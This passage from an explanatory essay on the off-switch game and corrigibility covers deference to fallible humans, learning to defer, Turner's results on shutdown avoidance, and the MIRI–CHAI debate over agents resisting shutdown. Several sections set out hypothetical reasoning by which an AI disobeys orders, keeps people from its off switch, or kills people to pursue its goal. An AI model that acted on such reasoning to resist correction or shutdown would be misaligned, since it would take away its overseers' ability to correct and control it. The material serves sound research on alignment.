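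She also needs more power if she makes errors. Suppose an act she has to approve achieves only a fraction k of its usual effect, good or bad, perhaps because of the delay. Deferring is then worth k × (2.4 − 3.6e), and k must be high enough to bring this above 1.2.

| Error rate | Value of deferring at full power | Lowest k at which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.40 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 2.04 | 0.59 |
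| 20% | 1.68 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 1.32 | 0.91 |
| 40% | 0.96 | 1.25 |

The agent should defer to a human who never errs even if she loses up to half of the act's value. If she is wrong three times in ten, it should defer only if she loses no more than a tenth. At an error rate of 40%, she would have to be more effective than the agent to justify deferring.

### Blocking good acts and allowing bad ones

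A single error rate does not distinguish between two kinds of mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) separates them by treating the human as a rational player with a random utility function. With some probability she maximises the true utility function, u, and otherwise she maximises its opposite, −u. She has only two options, so maximising −u means picking the wrong one.

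Chance first settles whether the act is good or bad, and then which of the two functions she has. That makes four possible games. In two of them she and the robot want the same thing, and in the other two their interests are exactly opposed. The robot doesn't know which game it is in, so it averages over all four. For that it needs five numbers: the probability that the act is good, the average value of a good act, the average value of a bad one, and the human's chance of being right in each case. Deferring is worth

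P(good) × P(she is right, if good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(she is wrong, if bad) × average loss

(The theorem as printed has her chance of being *right* about a bad act in the last term, but the proof has the correct version.)

In the example, let f be the chance that the human blocks a good act and g the chance that she allows a bad one. Deferring is worthwhile as long as 2f + g is below 1, so blocking good acts weighs twice as heavily against deferring as allowing bad ones. A human who never blocks a good act is worth deferring to even if she stops only one bad act in ten, while one who stops every bad act is worth deferring to only if she blocks fewer than half of the good ones.

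This version works for beliefs of any shape, whereas the original analysis of human error assumes a bell curve. But the five numbers are enough only if her error rate doesn't vary with how good or how bad the act is. Suppose good acts are worth 1 or 7 with equal probability, for an average of 4, and she blocks half of the acts worth 1 and none of those worth 7. She is right about 75% of good acts, so the formula gives an average of 3 from them. The true average is 3.75, because all her mistakes are on acts worth 1.

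### Mistakes where little is at stake

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model exactly this kind of human, whom they call *noisily rational*. Her chance of allowing the act is

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and β measures how irrational the human is. At β = 0 she is perfectly rational, and as β grows her choices approach a coin toss. In the example with +4 and −3, a human with β = 1 blocks the good act 2% of the time and allows the bad one 5% of the time. At β = 3, those figures rise to 21% and 27%, but deferring is still worth 1.58. The robot should act on its own only once β passes about 5.3.

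For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive a formula that splits the incentive to wait into two parts:

incentive = σ² × (her average sensitivity to U) − |μ| × (probability that she corrects the robot)

The human's sensitivity is how fast her chance of approving an act rises as the act gets better. She makes a correction when she overrules the robot's best guess. The second part is what the robot would lose from her corrections if they were unrelated to how good the act is. The first part is what the robot gains because they are related, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty about U.

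Suppose the human judges U with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1, and allows the act if her estimate is positive. If the robot's belief about U has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, its incentive to wait for her decision falls from 0.08 with a perfect human to −0.02, so it should act without waiting. If the standard deviation of its belief is 2 instead, the same human error only reduces the incentive from 0.40 to 0.32, so the robot should still defer to her.

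"The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler would hardly understand a fault in its driving, let alone respond sensibly.

A robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants defers too readily. In the example, suppose a designer programs it to think the act is as likely to be bad as good, although the true chance that it is good is still 60%. The robot will now defer to a human who is wrong up to 43% of the time. If the human is wrong 40% of the time, deferring yields 0.96 on average, while acting would yield 1.2.

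### A human who can't see everything

People also make wrong decisions because they lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models this case as a game in which the human and the AI share the same payoffs but each may observe only part of the situation.

In the +4 and −3 example, suppose the human no longer knows whether the act is good. Like the robot, she starts out 60% confident that it is, and she then gets a hint that is right 70% of the time. After a hint that the act is bad, its expected value is −0.26, so she blocks it. She makes the wrong decision 30% of the time, and deferring to her has an expected value of 1.32.

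If the hint is right only 60% of the time, the act still has an expected value of +0.5 after a hint that it is bad. A rational human therefore ignores the hint and always approves, so deferring is worth 1.2, the same as acting. As long as she knows everything the robot knows, deferring to her can't be worse than acting, because she discounts her own weak evidence.

Deferring can be worse than acting when the robot has information the human lacks, even if she reasons perfectly well. Suppose the robot's sensors raise the probability that an act is good to 90%, and it has no way of telling her. She relies on a hint that is right 70% of the time, and blocks the act whenever the hint is unfavourable. Deferring is then worth 2.43 and acting 3.3, so the robot should act. If it could show her the sensor reading, she would approve the act whatever the hint, and the robot would lose nothing by deferring.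 Some of what looks like human error is therefore a reason to explain the robot's proposal better.

### An agent that learns from her choices

In all of these versions, the robot starts with beliefs about U. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) objects that the random-utility version leaves out how a robot learns what the human wants, and that a person who minimises her own utility is unrealistic. The first objection is fair, but the second matters less than it seems when the person has only two options.

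They recast the problem as a *signalling game*, in which one player has private information and sends the other a message. The human's message is a set of choices between pairs of acts. The robot uses those choices to estimate, with a margin of error, how much she values each act. It then carries out a new act, keeps to the status quo, or defers and lets her pick between the two. A *boundedly rational* human behaves rationally within the limits of her abilities. The main model represents those limits by adding random noise to the value of each act before she compares them, so she mostly confuses acts of similar value. Their proposition covers four cases.

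| | Robot certain of her utilities | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Boundedly rational human | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if its expected value is at least as high as that of both alternatives |

If the human is fallible, uncertainty is necessary for deference but doesn't guarantee it. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that nobody should build such a robot around a model that gives only a single best estimate of the human's utilities. They ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences, and compared four ways of estimating the utilities. The robot never deferred when it used a single best estimate. It sometimes deferred when it used any of the three methods that tracked uncertainty. Those three gave similar results, so even a rough measure of uncertainty was much better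 than none. The simulated humans erred exactly as the model assumes, so the simulations check the mathematics but provide little evidence about real people.

If sending messages lowers the robot's utility, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a rational human, to whom it would otherwise be indifferent about deferring. An uncertain robot defers only if the expected benefit makes up for the loss. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a human who values her role as supervisor shouldn't penalise the robot for asking.

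They also point out that some apparent errors come from the way the robot asks its question. Suppose the owner cares about both price and quality and has no settled way of trading them off. If the robot makes her choose between a cheap stapler and a good one, she may pick the cheap one on Monday and the good one on Friday. The robot will interpret the reversal as irrationality and become less willing to defer, although she has made no mistake. Letting her answer that she can't rank the two would prevent this.

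### When obedience is costly

An agent that keeps receiving orders from a fallible person can learn to serve that person better than it would by obeying every order. Suppose the owner wants either staples or paperclips all year, and the agent at first considers them equally likely. Every morning she orders one, and 20% of the time she orders the wrong one by mistake. An agent that obeys each order makes the right product on 80% of days. An agent that follows the majority of the last five orders is right 94% of the time. If she orders staples four days running and paperclips on the fifth, the probability that she wants staples is 98%, so the agent serves her better by ignoring the latest order.

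*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this situation in general. A human who knows her preferences gives orders, and a robot decides each time whether to obey. The paper defines the *autonomy advantage* as the extra reward the robot expects from following its own estimate of her preferences instead of the order. For the best possible robot, this advantage is never negative, because it can always choose to obey.

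"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. If she never errs, her latest order is the best action under every set of preferences that fits her orders so far, so it is also the best action on average across those sets. If she does err, the robot gradually learns what she wants and stops following orders that don't serve her preferences.

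In the simulations, the robot chose among ten actions, and the human's preferences were weights on ten features of each action. The more irrational the human was, the larger the robot's advantage over simple obedience eventually became, but it took longer to appear because erratic orders are poor evidence of what the human wants. The robot obeyed less and less over time, until it followed only the orders that were right. A robot that has learned this much defers to the human only when it already agrees, which is the problem of fully updated deference.

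This makes a case for disobedience, but only for a robot with a correct model of the human. Milli and colleagues tested what happens when the model is wrong. A robot that lacked some of the features the human cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and could serve the human worse than a blindly obedient robot would. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than necessary but still did better than blind obedience. Because missing features do more harm than extra ones, a designer who is unsure what people care about should include too many features rather than too few.

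Misjudging how error-prone the human is matters less for a *maximum-likelihood* robot, which adopts whichever preferences make her orders most probable and ignores its prior beliefs. If it makes this mistake, it multiplies all its estimated weights by the same number, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The same mistake can change the ranking for the theoretically best robot, because that robot balances her orders against its prior beliefs, and the right balance depends on how error-prone she is.

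The maximum-likelihood robot also follows her first order as long as some set of preferences would make that order the best one (with a technical limit on the size of the weights). Milli and her co-authors use this to test for missing features. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had come first. If it often wouldn't have, its model probably lacks something she cares about, and it should go on obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing and as well when none were. The researchers advise aiming eventually for robots that judge when to obey, and meanwhile making sure that any mistakes are on the side of obedience.

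### Free information

The argument that a robot should wait for a rational human resembles an older result about learning. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that somebody who maximises expected utility should never turn down free information before a decision. Suppose the agent is about to learn which one of several possibilities E is true, and let a stand for an act open to it. Then

Σ P(E) × max_a EU(a given E) ≥ max_a EU(a)

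The left side is the value of learning first and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Whatever the agent learns, it can still choose the act it would have chosen anyway, so learning can't lower its expected utility. This is the maximum-average inequality again, with pieces of evidence in place of candidates.

The theorem requires the information to be free, meaning that getting it changes neither the options nor the utilities. It also requires the agent to maximise expected utility and to be certain that it will revise its credences correctly, by *conditionalisation*, which means that its new credence in a claim is its old credence in that claim given the evidence.

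Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, doubts that artificial agents will meet these conditions. An agent whose decision theory gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse free evidence because the evidence could mislead it. An agent with imprecise credences, such as "somewhere between 30% and 60%", may refuse it too. Designers could avoid building such agents, but many people are wary of risk and may want machines that share their caution.

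Conditionalisation is also computationally demanding. No efficient method is known for doing it exactly, and even approximating it well is hard in general. A sufficiently reflective agent would therefore allow that it might update badly. In the example with +4 and −3, suppose the agent can learn for free whether the act is good but thinks it might draw the wrong conclusion. It should refuse the information if the chance of a wrong conclusion exceeds one third, for the same reason that it should refuse to defer to a human who errs that often. Neth has shown in other work that any chance of faulty updating, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation.

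### Misleading answers

Neth's second objection applies even to an agent that meets all of Good's conditions. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. If the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 on average and deferring to a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that she would like the hotel, and booking is worth 40 on average and deferring 40.5.

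Now suppose there is a small chance that her answer doesn't match her preference, because Rob mishears her or she lies, perhaps to herself. In the second case above, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so the highest tolerable error rate is 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. Above that, Rob should book without asking. In the first case, the same formula gives 31%. If the error rate is above zero, Rob stops deferring once he is confident enough.

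This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because deferring to Alice is different from learning from her. If her answers are wrong 2% of the time, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book whatever she said. Rob has no objection to listening, but deferring takes away his option of overruling her.

One reply is that if Rob's beliefs are sensible, a refusal from Alice probably is a mistake, so Rob is right not to defer. Neth accepts this. But the game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, and they now have to specify the robot's prior beliefs about those preferences correctly, which is presumably just as hard. A robot with strange priors could be confident that people won't mind if a climate plan turns the sky permanently orange as a side effect, and go ahead without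 asking.

The 1.2% limit is too strict if Alice errs less often when more is at stake. Suppose she misjudges the hotel's value to her by a random amount with a standard deviation of 12 and approves if her estimate is positive. She is wrong about 8% of the time, yet deferring roughly breaks even, because most of her mistakes concern hotels she would barely like or dislike. Lies and misheard answers may not follow that pattern. Neth's conclusion that deference isn't *guaranteed* holds in either case, and he adds that even one failure could be catastrophic if the act is irreversible. It is harder to say how often agents would fail to defer in practice, since nobody in this debate has measured the error rates.

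### Comparing losses

Researchers in machine learning face a more routine version of this decision when they train a program to handle some cases itself and pass the rest to an expert, such as a doctor reading scans. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe the standard approach, called *learning to defer*. The designers train the program's predictions and its rule for passing cases on together, so as to minimise the average total loss. That loss is the program's own on the cases it keeps, and the expert's plus the cost of asking on the others. The resulting rule is to defer when

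agent's expected loss > expert's expected loss + cost of asking

Under an older rule, which C. K. Chow analysed in 1970, the program abstains whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level. The two rules can disagree in both directions. Suppose a mistake loses 1 unit of utility and asking the expert loses 0.02. A program that is 55% sure should decide the case itself if the expert would be right only half the time. A program that is 90% sure should pass the case on if the expert would be right 99% of the time, since the expected loss is 0.10 if the program decides and 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03 if it asks.

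The same rule applies to the off-switch example. Acting has an expected loss of 1.2 relative to the best possible result of 2.4, and deferring to a human with error rate e has an expected loss of 3.6e, plus c, the utility lost by asking. Deferring is therefore better when 1.2 > 3.6e + c. If the human is wrong 20% of the time, the agent should ask her as long as c is less than 0.48.

Lin and colleagues add that timing matters when an agent takes many steps in a row. Waiting may show the agent whether it needs help, but if it takes an irreversible step in the meantime, the expert can rescue less. For example, an agent gains little by calling the owner if it recognises its doubts only after pouring the steel.

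The rule is harder to apply to an agent that is unsure of its utility function than to scans. A hospital can estimate how often the doctor and the program are wrong by checking old diagnoses against what later happened to the patients. The factory agent can't check the owner's decisions this way, because it would have to know which utility function is right to count her mistakes. Its estimate of her error rate therefore depends partly on the same uncertain beliefs that made it consider deferring.

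## Asking the human first and then acting alone

An agent that has ruled out acting on its own best guess can leave the factory to the owner, or it can ask her which product she wants and keep running the factory itself. In the opening example, asking her yielded 95 useful boxes and deferring yielded 60. To justify deferring, the agent therefore has to show that it beats both asking and the compromise policy.

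### A tenth of the budget for an exact answer

Suppose the agent has a budget of 1 and ten equally likely candidate utility functions, each with its own project. A project's score is the square root of the money spent on it. The human always answers correctly, but asking her costs the agent a tenth of its budget. If she works alone, she has half the agent's productive power, equivalent to a budget of 0.5.

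| Policy | Money reaching the right project | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Split the budget evenly | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Defer to the human | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Ask, then act alone | 0.9 | 0.95 |

If an answer costs a share c of the agent's budget and the human has a budget of r, asking beats deferring whenever

1 − c > r

This holds for any returns to spending, since all the money goes to the right project under both policies. Here, deferring to the human is worthwhile only if the human has more than 90% of the agent's power.

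The number of candidates doesn't appear in the formula, which removes most of the advantage that diversity gave to deferring. With a million equally likely candidates, a human needs just over a millionth of the agent's budget to beat an even split. But twenty yes-or-no questions that each halve the list can identify one candidate in a million. If each question uses a thousandth of the budget, the agent has 98% left after asking them, so the human now needs 98% of the agent's original budget. Doubling the number of candidates adds only one question.

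Mistaken answers strengthen the case for deferring, but less than one might expect. Suppose the human would always fund the right project herself but sometimes names the wrong one when the agent asks. The agent updates its credences on her answer and divides the remaining 0.9 of its budget optimally. With two equally likely candidates, asking still beats deferring if her answers are right more than two thirds of the time. With ten candidates, and her mistakes spread evenly over the other nine, her answers have to be right about 74% of the time.

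If the factory owner can't put what she wants into words, the agent can watch her work. Suppose she runs the line by hand in January and the agent takes over in February, making whatever she was making. She produces 5 boxes and the agent about 92, so the total is slightly higher than when the agent asks. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that she makes the wrong product in January and would have kept making it all year. The agent would copy that mistake, so the expected number of useful boxes is 77, compared with 48 if the agent deferred to her all year. The risk of her error lowers both figures by 20%, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer deferring.

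Deferring does better if the owner can repair the agent after switching it off. If she takes ten days to repair it and set it to make the right product, she loses less than 3% of the year, while asking loses her 5%. An agent that expects this should let her switch it off. But it has to believe that the repaired machine will pursue the right goal, and it judges that by its present understanding of the right goal.

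### Why the agent might resist the off switch

Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) hoped that an AI unsure of its goal would accept being switched off. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objected that such an AI could learn from the human first and then act alone. MIRI's argument first grants the conditions under which CHAI's proposal would work.

1. The agent has three candidates, U₁, U₂ and U₃, with a credence of one third in each. No single outcome is close to the best under all three.
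2. It believes that what people do depends on which candidate is right. If U₂ is right, for example, people pursue a goal V₂, which may differ somewhat from U₂, and what they achieve still scores fairly well under U₂.
3. The agent starts to act on U₁. When it sees its programmers approaching the off switch, it concludes that U₁ is wrong and divides its credence equally between U₂ and U₃.
4. It can carry on with U₁, pursue U₂, pursue U₃, pursue a mixture of the two, or shut down and leave people to pursue V₂ or V₃.

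Suppose the agent's best score under each candidate is 1, and a policy aimed at one candidate scores 0 under the others. With linear returns, aiming at U₁ now has an expected score of 0, while aiming at U₂, U₃ or the mixture has an expected score of 0.5. If people working without the agent would score 0.6 under whichever candidate is right, the agent should shut down, even if their goal differs slightly from its own.

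MIRI objects that the list in step 4 is incomplete. The agent could also prevent the shutdown, gather evidence until it knows whether U₂ or U₃ is right, and then pursue that one. If learning uses a tenth of its resources, this option scores 0.9.

The agent doesn't need to have learned anything yet to act on this argument. Suppose that it spends the same tenth on learning but succeeds only with probability q, and otherwise pursues the mixture with what is left. Staying on is then worth

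0.9q + 0.45 × (1 − q)

This exceeds 0.6 when q is above one third, so an agent that thinks it will probably fail to learn the right candidate can still have a reason to keep people away from the switch.

A designer also can't rely on the agent failing to anticipate what it will learn. A rational agent's expected credence tomorrow equals its credence today, because if it expected the evidence to make it more confident of staples on balance, it should already be more confident. If designers can foresee that an agent will eventually want to act without them, a sufficiently capable agent can foresee it too, and will behave accordingly before it sees the evidence.

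An agent's goal can differ from people's goals without causing conflict. The best outcome may be the same under both, or the agent may have a limited task that it can finish without using resources people want for other things. If the difference is small, the agent may also expect to lose more by resisting than it would gain.

### An agent that can't learn

The agent has a reason to defer only if it believes that people would make staples if staples are right and paperclips if paperclips are right. But then what people make is evidence about which candidate is right, so we can't rescue the proposal by making the agent believe that it can't learn this by watching them.

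Suppose instead that people would do the same thing whichever candidate utility function is right. Then the agent could not learn which one is right from their behaviour, but they would be following a compromise policy. A more powerful agent could follow the same policy and get a better result.

This argument has a small gap, because the owner's behaviour might reveal what she wants only after she has switched the agent off and started the line. If the agent has no other way to find out, it can't combine her knowledge with its own power, and deferring may be the best it can do. But it would then have a strong reason to look for another way, such as asking her an unexpected question or reading her old letters. A designer who wanted it to keep deferring would have to block every other way of finding out.

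Making the uncertainty impossible for anyone to resolve wouldn't help either, because people would then know no more than the agent does.

### Russell and Yudkowsky on when learning stops

Russell's replies, which Alexander published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, apply the off-switch game to the agent's learning. He treats "do nothing, keep observing" as another action the agent can propose. If people might object, perhaps because the agent is using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks, the agent should let them decide. He asks what the problem would be if observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

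This works if the human is rational, because she would stop the agent from observing only when observing did harm. It is less reliable if she makes mistakes. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that observing is useful, and suppose wrongly stopping it would lose as much as wrongly allowing it. The formula for tolerable error then implies that the agent should let her decide only if she is wrong less than 1% of the time.

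Russell also describes an agent that starts with weak beliefs about what people want and gradually improves those beliefs. While it can still learn, it acts cautiously, asks permission and observes more. Yudkowsky answers that it will stop exploring before it is certain, as soon as it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining doubts. It can also foresee this point and defend itself in advance.

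In the factory example, the agent stops asking once its credence in staples is above 95%, because it then expects to make more useful boxes by starting on staples at once than the 95 it would make after asking. It has even less reason to hand over to the owner, who would make 60. Yet at a credence just above 95%, the agent still has nearly a one in twenty chance of spending the whole year on the wrong product.

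They also disagree about how close the agent has to get. Russell considers an agent whose list lacks the right utility function but includes one so similar that maximising it gives people at least 99.9% of what they could have had. He thinks this is probably far better than people could manage unaided. Yudkowsky worries about a different kind of error. He expects any learning rule that anyone can now state to end up so far from human values that maximising the result would destroy everything of value.

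Alexander illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People tell it to shut down because they know their favourite colour and it doesn't. It asks what the colour is, they say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips. Alexander adds that an agent whose goal is only 0.1% different from people's would refuse to shut down for the same reason. He may be right, but if people would lose only 0.1% of the possible value, they would be unwise to insist on shutting it down. Russell objects that an agent would behave like the one in the story only if its designer had ruled out every goal except coloured paperclips.

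Russell thinks having a machine search for human values is already progress. He compares this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing a correct algorithm is much easier than writing down the answer. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than a full description of them, but denies that this makes the machine any easier to switch off. If the rule were missing even one line, the machine would not let anybody add it. If the rule were perfect, the machine would be what Alexander calls a *sovereign*, an AI so good that nobody needs to stop it.

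### If the agent is right, why switch it off?

Some defenders of utility uncertainty accept that the agent may resist being switched off but deny that this is a fault. They argue that if the right utility function is on the agent's list, the agent stays on because it expects to achieve more under that function than people would without it. If it is correct, switching it off would make people worse off by their own standards. Otherwise, it has made an ordinary mistake, perhaps because of a bug in its code, and bugs can undermine any design. More capable agents should also make fewer mistakes.

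The last step is the weak point, because what the agent counts as a mistake depends partly on its rule for working out what people want. Greater intelligence will help it apply that rule, but won't show it that the rule is wrong.

The owner, unlike the agent, can doubt the agent's rule. In the square-root example, suppose she thinks the agent may have been built with a faulty rule, in which case it will achieve nothing of value. Letting it ask and then act is still better for her than switching it off, as long as the chance of a fault is below about 25%. If a faulty agent would do as much harm as a perfect one would do good, the limit is about 13%. The agent does not make this calculation because it has no doubts about its rule, so it would resist her even when she is right to switch it off.

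Many researchers don't expect to write a learning rule that gives the right answer, even with unlimited evidence, so they want an agent that lets people step in and correct it when the rule fails. Uncertainty about the goal can't provide this safeguard permanently, because evidence reduces the uncertainty even when the rule is unsound, which is when the safeguard matters most.

Utility uncertainty may still be useful for a while. An agent with a lot left to learn has many reasons to consult people, and researchers might improve their models of human preferences quickly enough to keep up with more capable machines. On this view, uncertainty doesn't have to make an agent defer once it has learned everything it can.

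Other critics would accept an AI that refused to shut down if it were maximising expected utility under the right beliefs about human values. Such an AI would be *aligned*, meaning that it pursues what people actually want, but not corrigible. These critics reject the approach because they doubt that anybody can give an AI those beliefs. The AI would need a list of candidate utility functions that includes the right one, and a rule for interpreting human behaviour as evidence about which one is right. No fact about the world settles which rule is correct.

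Suppose the agent thinks its owner is equally likely to want paperclips or staples, and she then orders staples. If the agent assumes that she orders what she wants 90% of the time, its credence in staples rises to 90%, and a hundred such orders would make it practically certain. If it assumes that her orders only follow what her competitors sell, its credence stays at 50% even after a hundred orders. The agent can't test either assumption against what she really wants, because it needs the assumption to find that out.

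The agent only needs a good enough idea of what people want by the time it has little left to learn. A household robot, for example, can be useful without working out the perfect cleaning schedule, as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

### What the human knows about her own goal

An agent could also doubt itself. *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, defines the problem by describing an agent that sees itself as its programmers see it. The agent would consider itself incomplete and possibly flawed, and would regard their attempts to correct it as good.

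To give the agent a reason for this attitude, designers have to decide what it should believe about the human's knowledge of her own utility function. The possibilities in the table all assume that she reasons perfectly from what she knows, except about some mathematics in the last row.

| What the agent believes about her | How the agent learns | Why this isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| She knows her utility function and knows about the agent | She sends it the function, perhaps as a computer program | Real people can't write their utility functions down |
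| She knows her utility function but not that the agent exists | It infers the function from her behaviour | She can't correct an agent she doesn't know about |
| She knows her utility function, and the agent can examine her brain | It predicts what she would do in any situation and stops observing her | Its rule for inferring values has to be right from the start |
| She is unsure and can never find out | Nobody can learn anything more | Maximising the average is the same as having a known goal |
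| She discovers her utility function gradually, through moral intuitions | It keeps her as a source of intuitions, or predicts them from her brain | She would have to report them exactly, or its predictions would have to be right |
| She can state her utility function, except for some hard mathematics | It does the calculations | She still has to turn her values into a mathematical problem |

The fifth row comes closest to how people experience moral questions. It gives the agent a lasting reason to keep the human around, but only as a way to measure what is right. If the agent can predict her future intuitions by examining her brain, it no longer needs her even for that. In all of these cases, she knows nothing about the agent's *learning rule* that would give it a reason to let her change the rule.

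The missing piece seems to be an agent that expects to reach the wrong answer even after taking all the evidence into account, including the evidence that it will be wrong. The Death in Damascus puzzle has a similar structure. A man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death, who predicts people extremely well, has told him that he will die in whichever city he chooses, so either choice gives him a reason to change his mind. For the agent, shutting down would have to be the one choice that doesn't give it a reason to change its mind. Decision theorists can model the puzzle, but it isn't clear that any of their solutions would produce a corrigible agent.

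A more direct approach is to have the agent learn how people want it to behave along the way, as well as what they want in the end. It shouldn't be hard to learn that people would rather it accept corrections than take someone apart to find out what corrections she would have made. Suppose the factory owner values being able to stop the machine whenever she likes at 40 boxes. Asking her and then ignoring the off switch is now worth 95 − 40 = 55, and deferring is worth 60. An agent that has learned this preference will therefore let her switch it off, but it might not if she valued control less. She might also want a switch that works without the agent deciding whether to let her use it.

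### Keeping options open until the answer comes

The owner may take a while to answer, and the agent has to do something in the meantime. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) study an agent that will learn its goal from a human at some unknown later time. They give the example of a restaurant kitchen that prepares for a range of likely orders before its first customer arrives.

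In the model, each candidate is a *reward function*, which gives a number to each state the agent might be in. The agent adds up the rewards over time, multiplying the reward at step i by γⁱ. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The human reveals the right function at a random step t, and the agent's actions don't affect t. The agent then follows the best policy for that function, so the only open question is how it should act before the reveal.

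Turner and his co-authors prove that the value of a waiting policy is the sum of two parts:

(1 − γ) × E[Σ γⁱ × R̄(sᵢ), from i = 0 to t] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ × POWER(sₜ)]

E is the expected value, and sᵢ is the state at step i. R̄ is the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by the agent's credences, so the first part measures how well the agent does by its current best guess. POWER measures how much the agent could achieve from a given state if it knew the right function, averaged over the candidates and excluding the current step's reward. The second part is therefore the value of the options the agent still has when the human answers.

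An agent that must act now can do no better than choose the action with the highest expected utility, averaged over the utility functions it thinks might be right. If it can wait and ask the human which function is right, it can choose an action to suit the answer. Its expected utility then comes closer to the average of the highest utilities achievable under each function, provided it hasn't closed off too many options.

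How the agent should balance following its best guess against gaining POWER depends mostly on how soon the human's answer will come. If the answer never comes, the agent can't do better than the compromise policy, which maximises R̄. If it already has the answer, it doesn't need to wait. If every state is equally good by its current best guess, it should maximise the POWER it expects to have when the answer comes. If POWER is the same everywhere, it can follow its best guess without losing any options.

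The calculation becomes simpler if the agent has the same chance p of learning the answer at every step. It can then treat the problem as if it had a single known reward function:

R′(s) = (1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × (average over the candidates of the best total reward from s)

The agent discounts this reward by (1 − p)γ per step, because the wait may end at any step. In general, planning under this kind of uncertainty is extremely hard to compute, but efficient methods exist for problems with one known reward function.

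In the factory, suppose the agent has enough steel for 100 boxes and can turn it all into one product in a day. It can't turn finished paperclips back into steel. Each day of delay reduces the value of a box by 1%. If it makes paperclips today, it expects 40 useful boxes. If it holds the steel until the owner answers, the expected value is

100 × pγ / (1 − γ + pγ), with γ = 0.99

| Average wait for an answer | Value of waiting | Best choice if the agent must keep control | Best choice if it can also defer today |
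|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 91 | Wait | Wait |
| 50 days | 66 | Wait | Wait |
| 100 days | 50 | Wait | Defer |
| 200 days | 33 | Make paperclips | Defer |

The last column assumes that deferring today is still worth 60 boxes. An agent that has to keep control should hold the steel if the expected wait is less than about 149 days. If it can defer, it should do so once the expected wait exceeds 66 days. A slow answer can therefore make deferring better than asking, even if the answer is always right and the delay is the only drawback of asking.

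Turner and colleagues tested whether a simple form of caution helps an agent in this position, using two small grid worlds in which an agent had to reach a goal. In one, the quickest route pushed a crate into a corner, where the agent could never get it out. In the other, a person walked back and forth in the agent's way. The cautious agent lost points for changing its ability to pursue 20 randomly chosen goals, while an ordinary agent was rewarded only for reaching the goal. The researchers revealed the right reward function at step 10 of 20 and scored both agents on how well they could do over the whole run.

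The researchers repeated the scoring with 1,000 random reward functions. The cautious agent did better with 78% of them in the crate world but only 49% in the world with the person, where its average advantage was small. They couldn't explain the difference. When the right function rewarded reaching the goal and penalised the side effect, the cautious agent had a large advantage in both worlds. It lost only slightly when they reversed the signs of that function, which made the side effect desirable.

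These results support the idea that an agent can keep useful options open without a good list of candidates. But the worlds were tiny, and the researchers say they designed the cautious method to pass the tests with the penalised side effect.

Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a factory example of why the waiting policy matters. A robot breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified its goal badly. They correct the goal immediately, but the equipment is still broken. An agent that gave enough weight to its future options would have been more careful.

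The same weight on future options can lead an agent to avoid being switched off. An agent that is off can't act on what it would have learned about which utility function is right, so switching it off usually removes most of its POWER. Turner proves that, in a range of environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation. An agent waiting to learn which of many functions is right therefore has a reason to stay on, unless people would achieve enough without it.

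In the model with the delayed answer, the agent never gains by silencing the human, because her message only gives it more information about a goal it already has. Turner and his co-authors warn that real agents may prevent people from correcting them, or may move out of easy reach.

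## When the answer can be steered or the right function is missing

Asking usually beats deferring because an agent that has learned the right utility function can pursue it with more power than the human has. This assumes that the agent can't influence the answer and that the right function is among its candidates. A design mistake can make either assumption false, and the agent often can't tell.

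### Cake or death

Armstrong describes an agent that gives 50% credence to a utility function that assigns one point per cake and 50% to one that assigns one point per death. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer, whose answer would settle which function is right.

The agent should ask. Half the time it would hear "cake" and score 1, and half the time "death" and score 3, for an average of 2. If it doesn't ask, its best option is three deaths, with an expected score of 1.5.

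Armstrong shows how a small error in the formula reverses this. Suppose the agent uses its present 50-50 credences to score what it would do after hearing the answer. A cake then counts for only 0.5, even after the programmer has said that cake is right, and three deaths count for 1.5. Asking now has an expected score of 1, less than the 1.5 for causing three deaths without asking, so the agent doesn't ask. The mistake is obvious here but easy to make in a larger system.

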